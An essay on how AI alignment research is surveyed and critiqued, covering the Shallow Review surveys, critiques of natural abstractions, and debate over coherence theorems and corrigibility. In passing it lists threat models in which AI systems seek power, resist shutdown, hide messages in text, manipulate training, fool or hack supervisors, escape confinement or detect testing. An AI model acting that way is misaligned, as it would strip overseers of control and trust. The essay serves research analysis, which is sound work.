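Infra-Bayesianism is among the hardest subjects to follow, so the overview did not simply favour easy ones. But Kosoy had published a research agenda, to which the entry refers readers, and her proposal leads from the mathematics to an AI with particular goals. This gave Larsen a theory of change to summarise even if he could not check every step. Garrabrant and Demski were working on several basic problems without a comparable plan for using the answers, and their entry is little more than a list. An overview of this kind can therefore cover difficult work well if the researcher has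 explained what it is supposed to lead to. It has much less to offer researchers who are still trying to understand the problem, which was the reason Demski had given for doing his own work.

University researchers were poorly covered for a related reason. David Krueger, who ran a lab at Cambridge, called the absence of academic groups a "pretty glaring oversight". Lifland said he knew little about most of them and offered to add brief write-ups if they sent any. Another commenter thought professors would be frustrated at having to explain work they had already published. Someone who had spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites replied that the work was quick to summarise, but it was hard to tell why the researchers were doing it.

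These researchers had described their methods in peer-reviewed papers, but the overview's format required a motive, which they had not stated there. One participant argued that the community should instead judge research by its technical content, because some work not intended to reduce catastrophic risk is more relevant than work done for that purpose. Judging technical content would have meant checking results, which takes far longer than three hours per agenda. The final version has entries for Krueger and three other academics, but Larsen wrote that he did not understand the research of one of them, Sam Bowman of New York University, well enough to comment.

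Newcomers used the overview heavily. A study group's event page, *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, lists one session on Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, chosen as the four biggest players, and a second that includes MIRI. A mistaken summary could determine which agendas these readers went on to study, so six weeks of public correction was valuable.

The corrections then stopped, and almost two years after publication a reader was still asking for an update. In November 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first of the template-based surveys, described the existing maps of alignment research as mostly too old to guide anyone.

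## The Shallow Reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025

The surveys that followed describe every agenda on the same template and mostly leave out their authors' verdicts. Two LessWrong users, technicalities and Stag, wrote the first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. It came 46th in the annual review of 2023 posts, one place above Kosoy's status report on her agenda. A year later, technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024) updated the list in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the third edition and also funds several agendas in it, including Kosoy's.

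No 2026 edition had appeared by early October 2026, but the earlier ones all came out near the end of the year. One of the 2025 authors said the team was thinking of updating the survey continuously instead of annually.

The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, criticized the field for having "nearly no ratchet" and for not keeping track of which agendas researchers had abandoned or renamed, or why. Its co-author technicalities recalled that when he entered the field, people warned him it was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on basic problems and methods. He concluded that they were right, because the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since.

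### How the authors built the 2025 edition

Arb Research collected about 3,300 candidate links: every paper on the preprint site arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post filed under AI. A language model filtered the links for relevance and assigned them to agendas. It missed things, so Arb went through the filtered links by hand and kept about 800.

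Reading the whole Alignment Forum helps reviewers find foundational work, because a paper on decision theory or game theory may not mention AI safety in its abstract.

In the 2025 review, Arb Research says its writers are specialists in almost none of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry, up from one hour in 2024. That comes to about 140 hours for about 70 agendas. Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours in 2022 on far fewer entries. Arb Research also had more help before publication. Ten friends reviewed the 80-page draft, and Arb then asked 50 researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew about. Kosoy and Wentworth are among the people thanked. This process is closer to refereeing than the corrections the 2022 overview received after publication, although many of the people thanked have their own work in the survey.

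The reviewers left out private documents and chat servers. They said they tried to include early and unclear work but mostly failed, and so "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper. This seriously limits their coverage of agent foundations, where some researchers are still working out what the problem is.

The 2023 edition had about 200 links and the 2024 edition about 300. The authors estimate that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which would have taken 300 links to about 360. Most of the rise to 800 in 2025 must have come from searching harder, as the authors partly acknowledge. If an agenda has more outputs listed in 2025 than in 2023, the increase may not reflect how much work its researchers did.

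### What an entry contains

Each entry has a short summary and a theory of change, which states how the research would reduce risk. In the theory of change for natural abstractions, researchers would first work out which concepts an AI uses, then find the part of the AI that acts like a goal and replace it with a pointer to what the user values.

The "general approach" field sorts work into engineering, which adjusts a system's outputs; behavioural work, which studies how outputs depend on inputs; cognitive work, which tries to understand the algorithms inside; and mathematics or philosophy, defined as "providing concepts for the other approaches". By that definition, theory is valuable for what it gives other researchers. The label is used inconsistently. Tiling agents, the study of how an agent could rewrite itself and keep its goals, is labelled cognitive, though one of its four outputs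 works through a small mathematical result.

The target case is how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter. In the easiest case, a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects its thinking, and the model could not easily deceive people without practice. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, hide messages in ordinary text and manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case lies between these two. The categories for both target cases and approaches come from Richard Ngo. Six of the nine theory entries target the worst case, compared with 12 of the other 65. Readers who think the worst case is unlikely could therefore skip most of the theory, whatever its quality.

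The other fields cover names, funders, outputs, known critiques and estimated full-time staff, where two people working half-time count as one. The staff estimates are often too wide to be much use. The tiling agents entry, for example, estimates between one and ten staff but names only Demski, who is also in the agent foundations entry. Adding up the estimates would therefore count some people twice. The first edition also gave funding amounts, but the 2025 edition does not collate public funding figures.

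### Thirteen problems from one researcher's list

The authors also guessed which "orthodox" alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The 13 problems come from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, titled *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. On the survey's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) calls the list noncanonical and says it belongs to one particular view of the field. The table gives that page's count of agendas for each problem and how many of those agendas are among the nine theory entries.

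| Orthodox problem | Agendas | Theory agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | 3 |
| An AI with a goal has reason to resist correction or shutdown | 6 | 4 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Goals learned in training may go wrong in new situations | 29 | 5 |
| Agents with different goals will all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 | 3 |
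| Plans that would prevent a catastrophe may be too complex to check | 0 | 0 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | 2 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | 1 |
| Humans may be unable to negotiate with a superintelligence as equals | 3 | 2 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 | 0 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | 0 |
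| A confined AI might escape | 8 | 0 |
| The transition to advanced AI should be fair and sane | 4 | 0 |

The nine theory entries make up 12 percent of the survey's 74 agendas and 8 percent of its outputs, but 16 percent of the matches between agendas and problems. They matter most for corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Only six agendas address it. Four are theory, and the other two are about how AI fits into human practices and institutions. The authors matched no entry on interpretability, evaluations or the training of current models to this problem. The table shows how few people outside theory work on corrigibility, which a list of papers would not show.

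The list also suits the research of its author, Dalrymple, who drew it up alongside his proposed solutions. The survey names him under Guaranteed-Safe AI, which aims to prove that an AI's outputs meet a formal specification, and matches that agenda to five of the 13 problems. No theory entry is matched to more than three. The survey matches none of the problems to capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, although more than 100 people work on them. Measuring a danger helps people working on nearly every problem in the table but doesn't solve any of them.

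Whether some of the low counts show neglect depends on assumptions about how the future will go. The two emptiest rows concern "pivotal processes", actions large enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. They look neglected to someone who thinks such an action is necessary, but not to someone who expects safety to come from many small improvements. Other counts are low because the survey leaves out policy and strategy, where more people presumably work on two of the problems, someone else deploying first and a fair transition. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a researcher on collective intelligence said the work in that field directly targeted both problems but was not really technical AI safety.

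The guesses are also conditional on the agenda succeeding, and the entries include no estimate of how likely that is. A theory with three researchers and a small chance of working therefore gets the same credit as a method that companies already use.

### The foundational entries

The 2023 edition divided theory into agency, corrigibility, ontology (how a mind divides up the world), cooperation and what it called "galaxy-brained" end-to-end plans. The 2025 edition kept corrigibility and ontology, no longer had the end-to-end heading, and had a separate section for work on interactions between several AIs. Arb Research described the newer agendas as "less charisma-based" and organised more by type of solution.

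These changes make it hard to follow an agenda from one edition to the next. The 2023 edition listed Steven Byrnes's work on the brain circuits behind social instincts under "Social-instinct AGI". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* omitted it when first published, and one of the authors restored the section after Byrnes pointed this out in the comments. The 2025 edition calls the entry "Brainlike-AGI Safety" and lists one to five staff and six outputs. A reader who compared only the headings might mistake it for a new agenda.

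The table below compares the main foundational entries of 2025 with capability evaluations. Behaviour alignment theory uses formal models to predict what powerful systems will do, such as whether they will seek power. It continues the kind of work Turner did.

| Agenda, 2025 | Estimated staff | Outputs | Target case | Orthodox problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | None given | 10 | Worst | 3 |
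| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 4 | Worst | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 | Worst | 3 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 3 | 6 | Worst | 3 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 1–10 | 10 | Worst | 2 |
| Capability evaluations | More than 100 | 34 | Average | 0 |

The agent foundations entry names eight people, but its list of outputs matches those names poorly. Its most frequent author, Cole Wyeth, is not among the eight, though he wrote or co-wrote at least four of the ten outputs, on subjects such as how idealised models of a universal AI fail when the agent is part of its world. Demski and Sam Eisenstat are among the eight, but the outputs under their own names appear in other entries.

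Arb Research moved their editorial into a separate piece, so the survey contains little about whether theory is making progress. In one passage, Demski recalls a decade in which research partners slowly drifted apart, until one spring he and his colleagues seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". The natural abstractions entry gives this some support, because it groups work by researchers who had earlier developed separate frameworks: Eisenstat's theory of concepts, Demski's post on the same theory, a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on causality between levels of abstraction, and Wentworth and Lorell's latest work on natural latents. But this grouping is the survey's, and researchers can share a subject without agreeing on much.

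### Whether the template favours experiments

Empirical agendas, which produce a steady stream of papers, have the largest output totals, with 57 for attacks on current models and 44 for sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. But the typical theory entry has seven outputs, not many fewer than the nine of the typical entry elsewhere. Theory has more outputs relative to staff. Kosoy's agenda has two per person, while capability evaluations have at most one for every three people.

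That comparison is unfair to the evaluators, just as the totals are unfair to the theorists. Each list is headed "some outputs", and more than 100 people surely produced more than 34 outputs in a year. The items also vary greatly in size. Under Kosoy's agenda, a category of LessWrong posts on infra-Bayesianism counts as one output, and so does a single paper on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than it could have done. Under agent foundations, a report on a fellowship counts as one output. Two items appear twice under capability evaluations.

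Work that exposes problems with an agenda can still add to its count of outputs. The outputs of behaviour alignment theory include *Serious Flaws in CAST*, in which Max Harms criticised his own proposal for making an AI corrigible. David Matolcsi's post on obstacles to the research appears as both an output and a critique under heuristic explanations, an agenda that tries to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. Such work is worth publishing, but the count can't measure progress because it treats a proposal and its refutation alike.

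A sceptic commenting on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* asked whether more than ten years of this research had produced even one genuine new proof. MIRI and Kosoy had published proofs well before then, but the survey would not have helped the sceptic find them. Its entries list titles and authors but do not separate theorems from essays or show whether anyone has checked a theorem.

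Asking for a theory of change seems more likely to put theoretical work at a disadvantage. The theory of change for capability evaluations is short. If companies and regulators know what models can do, they can tell which security measures they need. For agent foundations, researchers must understand agents in general, then prove what any aligned system must be like, and eventually design one that stays safe when it reflects on itself. Each step depends on the one before. The entry for tiling agents does little more than restate the aim, which is to build enough theory for AI systems to modify themselves without losing their goals.

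But a short path can depend on more assumptions than a long one, as the Shallow Reviews sometimes make clear. Their theory of change for iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models through training and feedback, lists eight assumptions, including that training does not produce systems with goals of their own and that it is hard for a model to deceive people without practice. More than 500 people work on this in some sense. Larsen gives odds of success but the Shallow Reviews do not, so readers have to judge whether eight assumptions about current models are more believable than three steps of unfinished theory.

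The lack of a ranking helps small agendas. Kosoy's three-person agenda has the same kind of entry as capability evaluations, however few people have read her posts. Unlike a post in the annual review, an agenda doesn't need votes, only some public work during the year. The 2025 review moved agendas without public work to a list at the bottom, after most of the researchers were asked whether anything was missing, and put inactive agendas in a "Graveyard". That rule would have put MIRI at a disadvantage in the years when it kept most of its results private.

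### Corrections and critiques

Researchers corrected entries after each edition came out. In the comments on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one researcher objected that the survey had listed "catastrophic Goodhart" as part of a MIRI project on how goal-directed systems think. The work concerns what can go wrong when a system pushes too hard on an imperfect measure of what people want, and the researcher considered it a study of optimisation instead. They also said that MIRI had not funded it. They had cut their hours at MIRI to work on it, and another fund paid for it several months later.

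Another commenter supplied two missing pieces of work on corrigibility, a competition entry and a comment. A search for papers would miss both, and even someone who had read every Alignment Forum post might not have read the comments.

The most serious error in the 2025 edition concerned AE Studio, a company that tests neglected alignment ideas. A commenter from the company reported that its three listed outputs had correct links but invented titles. The one critique listed did not seem to exist, and its link was a placeholder. The authors said they had written the survey entirely themselves, but they had used language models to extract details from the links they collected, which may be the source of the invented titles. AE Studio's staff could spot the mistake at once because they knew their own work, but most readers would have had to open every link.

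The critiques field is the closest part of the survey to a referee's report, although entries usually name critiques without explaining them. Arb Research searched LessWrong links, Google Scholar citations and other sources for critiques, but warned that technical ones are somewhat rare and that it had probably missed many. The entry for capability evaluations lists four, mostly research papers, including one showing that models often detect when someone is testing them. Natural abstractions also has four, including the 2023 critique by Chan and colleagues that came 14th in the annual review. Kosoy's agenda has one, by Matolcsi, who also wrote the only critique listed for heuristic explanations. The UK AI Security Institute's work on asymptotic guarantees tries to prove that a safety process would work given enough resources, and the only critique listed for it is the institute's own.

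Deep reviews are rare partly because they take so long to write. Under *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one commenter said they would have considered writing a deeper review if the shallow one had not existed. Another urged them to write it anyway, since the two serve very different purposes. The second commenter had written an opinionated assessment of someone else's agenda about three times. Each had taken around 100 hours, fifty times as long as an entry in the 2025 review, and that was only to explain clearly why they disagreed, without settling the disagreement.

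## Public critiques of foundational agendas

A few critics have spent a lot of time on the agenda they were criticising. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan explained John Wentworth's research agenda, formally proved two of its theorems, and criticised both the theory and his way of working. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page lists the post as a 45-minute read, and the proofs are in a separate document. Wentworth met them to explain his views and commented on early drafts, which made them less likely to criticise something he did not believe.

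### Different minds, similar summaries

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a short summary for a talk, Wentworth says that most human concepts are small summaries that leave out the detail a mind can ignore, and that very different minds arrive at roughly the same ones. A mouse fleeing a cat, for example, needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair, because noise wipes out the effect of a single hair long before it could reach the mouse. Other animals watching the cat would track much the same few facts, whatever they wanted from it. If the hypothesis is right, an advanced AI would probably have a concept of a tree or a person close to ours, and researchers could look for it inside the system.

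Jenner and colleagues separated two claims that readers often treated as one. The first is that many minds learn similar concepts. The second is a mathematical account in which those concepts are built from redundant information, which you can recover from many parts of a system. For example, you can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its atoms, but you can't tell how one atom is jiggling from a patch on the far side. They divided the two claims into nine smaller ones so that readers could accept some and doubt others.

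Wentworth had published reasonably detailed sketches of the two proofs, one of them for the Telephone Theorem, about a year and a half earlier. In another post he had written that he would ignore certain subtleties and hope a mathematician would clean them up, but none had.

The checking also revealed mistakes that Wentworth knew about but readers probably did not. He told Jenner and colleagues that the proof sketch for the first theorem in his post on redundant information was wrong, and that the theorem might be too. Another proof he had mentioned in 2022 had failed, and he now thought there was an 80 percent chance that the whole statement was false. He had once called it "basically proven" that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. When they pointed out that the theorems did not cover the size of the summary, Wentworth conceded in the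 comments that he had been overexcited.

### Two particles described in two ways

All of Wentworth's definitions of a natural abstraction began by dividing the world into variables. Jenner and colleagues objected that the result can depend on how you divide it, and gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line's midpoint.

To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose a coin toss puts both particles near +10 or both near −10. Each then shifts independently by about 1, with both shifts drawn from the same bell curve. One of Wentworth's definitions tests for redundant information by discarding a variable's value, drawing a new one that fits the values of the others, and repeating this with another variable. Any information about the starting state that survives must have been stored in more than one variable.

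The first way to describe the system is by the two particles' positions, which in this example are both near +10. If you discard the first position and redraw it, the new value will also be near +10, because the second position still shows which side the particles are on. The same happens when you redraw the second position. Redrawing preserves the result of the coin toss, so that result counts as redundant information and could be a natural abstraction.

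The same particles can also be described by their midpoint and the gap between them. The midpoint is near +10 or −10, depending on the coin toss, but the gap is small either way and so gives no information about the toss. If you discard the midpoint and redraw it using only the gap, the new midpoint is equally likely to be near +10 or −10. The first redraw therefore erases the result of the coin toss, which means the result was not redundant under this description.

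Both descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both. But under Wentworth's definition, a mind using one would have an abstraction that a mind using the other lacked.

Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division into variables, because influences travel locally. A sensible variable describes one small patch of space and time, and an animal's senses do not deliver variables that combine several distant patches. How a mind describes the inside of a patch should not matter, provided that you redefine small groups of neighbouring variables together.

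One author was tentatively sceptical, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seemed perfectly reasonable, even though the centre of mass depends on all of them at once. Many local changes of description can also add up to one that mixes distant variables, if the regions they affect overlap. Wentworth's answer excludes most of the strange ways to divide up the world, but he would still need either a definition of "local" that excludes the centre of mass or a reason why including it does no harm.

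Another of the critique's objections is that the theorems describe infinite limits, and the same particles illustrate the problem. A bell curve has no edge, so if you kept redrawing the positions forever, an extreme draw would eventually put the particles on the other side, and the result of the coin toss would be lost. With these numbers that would take an astronomically long time, but a theorem about the infinite limit doesn't account for how long it takes. Jenner and colleagues made the point with distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance may leave out most of the concepts people use.

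### From the critique to natural latents

Wentworth fully agreed about infinite limits, and he also agreed with an objection about how minds store information. Suppose one mind holds a message and another holds the same message scrambled by a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The two versions are equivalent in information theory, but someone who knew only one mind's concepts would not recognise the other's. Universal concepts would make alignment easier only if people could translate them.

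His later work addressed both problems, though perhaps not because of the critique. He said he had been working mainly on the storage problem for the past month and on finite cases for a couple of months. The authors had been talking to him during the project, which may have helped, but the published comments do not show how much.

In December 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*. Its definition applies to a finite list of variables and allows for approximation, which largely answers the objection about infinite limits. The 2025 Shallow Review's entry on *Natural abstractions* lists a later paper of theirs, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, on when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. This is closer to what the critics had asked for. But proving that a translation exists does not show that anyone could compute it,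 which was the difficulty with the scrambled message.

The March 2023 objection about the choice of variables also applies to the newer definition, unless Wentworth's argument from locality succeeds. The result of the coin toss is a natural latent of the two positions, because it can be worked out from either position and, once you know it, learning one position gives you no more information about the other. It is not a natural latent of the midpoint and the gap, because it cannot be worked out from the gap.

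Reviewers returned to the critique in the 2023 Review. Kosoy praised it and added her own criticism of the agenda: a claim that all minds learn the same concepts needs a theory of learning, including how much data and computation each concept takes. One author stood by the criticisms but was less sure that the post had been useful. The author had written it partly because many junior researchers seemed to have too rosy a picture of the agenda, and people now discussed natural abstractions much less. The author also regretted that trying to be so comprehensive had obscured the main disagreement, which was that Wentworth was "wildly more optimistic" about the agenda than the authors were. A third reviewer kept going back to the post to explain the hypothesis to others, and much of the post's lasting value seems to have come from its explanation of the agenda.

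### A missing theorem

A month before that critique, Elliott Thornley had published one with a much narrower target, *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). It examined the argument, which Kosoy later restated in her review, that capable agents must maximise expected utility and so pursue goals. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a number and choosing the option with the highest average. The argument's first step is that an agent that doesn't do this will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems cited for this step and found that none of them supported it.

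In the best-known theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern prove that you can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

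Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but has no preference between the egg and the album. A dollar is too little to change that, so it also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. If it had been exactly indifferent between the egg and the album, it would have preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar.

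No set of utilities fits these preferences. If having no preference between two options means that they have equal utility, then A has the same utility as B, and B has the same utility as A−. A and A− would then have equal utility, but the agent prefers A to A−.

Philosophers use a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off, to show that such an agent is irrational. The agent can keep A or give it up for a later choice between A− and B. It has no preference between A and B, so it may give up A. It also has no preference between A− and B, so it may then take A−. It ends up with the egg and one dollar less than if it had kept A.

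However, the agent does not have to take A− at the second step. Thornley proposed that it should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent would refuse A− and take B, which it likes no less than A−. Thornley argued that this rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. He also proved that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are consistent, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead.

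Thornley traced the error to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and quoted about a dozen later papers and posts that repeated it. One was Shah's post criticizing coherence arguments, which disputed only the later step from expected utility to goals.

### The argument in the comments

Much of the early discussion was about the title. Habryka called it straightforwardly wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to coherent behaviour. He compared the post to one claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions do not always hold. He also thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley replied that he was using the term as earlier authors had, and that whatever the theorems were called, none of them proved that an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless it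 can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky, whose essay on coherence was among those Thornley quoted, tried to supply the missing proof. He argued that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump without the agent objecting. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object. Yudkowsky then compared the example to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete case of an agent that was powerful and incoherent but still not dominated. Thornley restated the example with the three options, and other commenters asked Yudkowsky how that agent was dominated.

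A more troublesome objection was that an agent following the rule might behave exactly like one with complete preferences. On this view, decision theory describes what an agent does, regardless of what goes on inside it. If the agent once picked the egg over the album, it must refuse a slightly worse album from then on, as if it preferred the egg. Someone replied that it could still have no preference between the egg and a slightly better album. After enough varied choices, the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

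Thornley also revised the argument in response to comments. One reader described a case in which following the rule would be a mistake. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $50 for a lottery ticket it prefers, and the ticket wins nothing. If someone then offers it $49, the agent must refuse under the rule, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since its earlier choice. He also partly conceded a related point. Another commenter had described a money pump against agents with non-transitive preferences, who prefer A to B and B to C but do not prefer A to C. Thornley had first replied that an agent could escape by planning ahead. He now doubted that an advanced AI would always know which trades were coming, so there might be reason to expect transitive preferences after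 all.

In these exchanges, commenters did much of what a referee would do. They found a fault in the rule and a doubtful assumption, and the author replied to both in public. But a reader has to find these exchanges among more than a hundred comments, many of them about the title.

Kosoy objected in a review that the post attacked a weak version of the case for expected utility. Thornley replied that this version had long been prominent on LessWrong and that its failure had practical consequences. MIRI had tried and failed to design a useful agent that would let people shut it down, which Thornley blamed on MIRI's assumption that the agent's preferences had to be complete. In February 2024 he published a shutdown proposal that drops this assumption, and Kosoy thought it would be better to debate that proposal directly. Others looked for theorems that would support the case for expected utility.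 *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) proves one for a simplified world in which each action's result is certain and the agent cares only about the final state.

### A theorist on other people's plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares judged a range of other researchers' proposals by how they dealt with a single difficulty, which he called the sharp left turn. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point start working far beyond the situations it was trained on, but that its safe behaviour would not extend as well, and many of the properties that had kept it aligned would break. He thought the field was neglecting this problem.

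One agenda Soares criticized was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem studied by Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). The goal is to get an AI to report what it knows even when researchers cannot check the answer. One approach is to train an extra component, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions about it. Soares expected the reporter to fail just when the AI's abilities began to grow rapidly.

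Christiano replied that this seemed to mean only that ARC might not solve the problem. He thought that at most it repeated the earlier point that an AI might gain knowledge in some way other than its original training, and that the reporter would have to keep up. He found the discussion too vague to help him understand why Soares thought ELK was hard, but allowed that Soares could reasonably say the same of ARC's hopes for solving it. Christiano also described ARC's work as writing down precise versions of its ideas and then looking for the best arguments that they would fail, which gives a critic something definite to argue against.

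Soares was judging how much the work mattered, and his judgement depended on a forecast that Christiano did not share. No proof or experiment available in 2022 could have settled whether abilities would jump as Soares expected. The critique may still have been right, but it gave ARC little to correct.

Soares had more success with Wentworth, whose work he reviewed twelve days after Jenner and colleagues did. He had raised a problem with one of Wentworth's technical claims in conversation, but failed to get it across the first few times, when he put it abstractly. Once Soares had worked out exactly what the claim amounted to, Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. Wentworth later confirmed that Soares's written account had not seriously misrepresented him. Soares suspected that the claims about natural abstractions had similar faults, but said he could not state them as clearly.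 He encouraged people who wanted to help with alignment to try this kind of work.

### Searching where the light is

In December 2024 Wentworth criticised the whole field in a post titled *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. He compared alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Wentworth took it as given that most of the field was doing this. He referred doubters to earlier critiques, including Soares's, and spent most of the post on how it had happened.

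Wentworth attributed the field's focus on tractable problems to selection. A newcomer who works on the hardest part of alignment will probably have nothing to show after several months, and may lose heart or run out of money. One who picks an easier problem gets results, encouragement and perhaps a job. The people who stay then advise and hire the next newcomers. The field can come to concentrate on tractable problems this way even if nobody argues that they matter most. Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who would have a better chance of making progress on the hard problems.

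The loss of interest in Wentworth's own agenda gives the selection argument some support. A *Natural Abstractions* co-author suggested that one reason was excitement about newer directions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how to use untrusted models safely. These produce results quickly. But the co-author also noted that Wentworth was writing less about natural abstractions and had stopped mentoring in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, so newcomers were no longer introduced to his ideas there. Others might have looked at the agenda and quietly become more pessimistic. Only the first of these explanations supports the selection argument, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

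The argument also does not show which problems are important. A problem can be both tractable and urgent, and researchers who test current models generally believe that theirs is both. A lack of visible progress does not show that a problem is deep either, since outsiders would see the same lack of progress in a failing agenda.

In 2023, Jenner and colleagues objected that Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis had not had a major test almost two years after he announced the project. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Jenner and colleagues also wanted him to state his claims more precisely, so that a critic could refute one with a single counterexample instead of having to refute every possible reading of it.

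Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks and had plenty of other evidence, not all of it visible to outsiders. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend at the expense of finding the truth, and he preferred to add formal detail only once he knew it was the right kind. He expected that only people who had tried and failed many times to solve problems in agent foundations would see why the field needs a theory of abstraction.

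One author accepted much of this, and admitted to having put things in papers only to make the papers defensible. But the author thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster, and doubted that his style of argument would work for more than a few people in the long run. If Wentworth is right, outsiders will undervalue good theoretical work, and a field that relies on their judgement will drift towards whatever is easiest to study. But someone pursuing a mistaken theory could give the same answer in good faith. Precise statements would help outsiders tell good theories from mistaken ones, which is a reason to ask for them even early on.

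### Who had the time, and which agendas they chose

Training programmes and fellowships paid for some of the most detailed criticism. Lang worked on the natural abstractions critique as a MATS participant, and Thornley wrote his as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to Thornley's LessWrong profile, most of his earlier research had been about the moral importance of future generations. He therefore had the training to read the theorems closely but had not built a research agenda on them, whereas Kosoy and Demski reviewed work close to their own. Soares and Wentworth were established researchers with their own agendas. They could draw on years of experience, and each had an obvious interest in persuading others that the field was neglecting the problems he cared about.

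The detailed critiques came late. Jenner and colleagues finished the proofs about 18 months after Wentworth sketched them, and more than three years after he began work on natural abstractions. Thornley's post came almost four years after Yudkowsky's essay appeared on LessWrong and more than 15 years after Omohundro's paper. By then other researchers had built on the supposed theorems. Soares was quicker because he was assessing plans that people were still pursuing, which he could do without checking results.

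Critics also tended to choose well-known work. One reason for writing *Natural Abstractions* was the excitement among junior researchers, and Thornley chose an argument he considered moderately important to the basic case for AI risk. This is a sensible use of limited time, because a mistake in a popular argument misleads more people. Criticising well-known work also attracts readers. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page shows Thornley's post with 148 points, one fewer than the Yudkowsky essay it criticised. A critic of a little-read theory could expect far less attention, even for finding a serious error.

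Wentworth's work was also unusually easy to engage with for such technical work. He wrote in plain language with many examples, left gaps that someone with mathematical training could fill, and was willing to spend time with his critics. None of the four critiques checked the mathematics of Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism or of Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Funders had occasionally commissioned judgements of such work, as with Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment of MIRI, but on the forums reviews depended on volunteers. A reader who finds no critique of these theories can't tell whether specialists checked them and found nothing wrong, or whether nobody with the necessary skill had a few months to check them.

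## How paid and conference reviewers compare

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned experts to assess MIRI's work on agent foundations before deciding on a grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in its grant write-up that few people clearly had the background to judge this work, because it did not always belong to an academic subfield. The experts had more time and expertise than most forum voters, but they disagreed about both the mathematics and its importance.

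MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. All five belonged to what it called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. The other four were about logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. These four included logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, and an unfinished draft by Kosoy. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what another new researcher might contribute.

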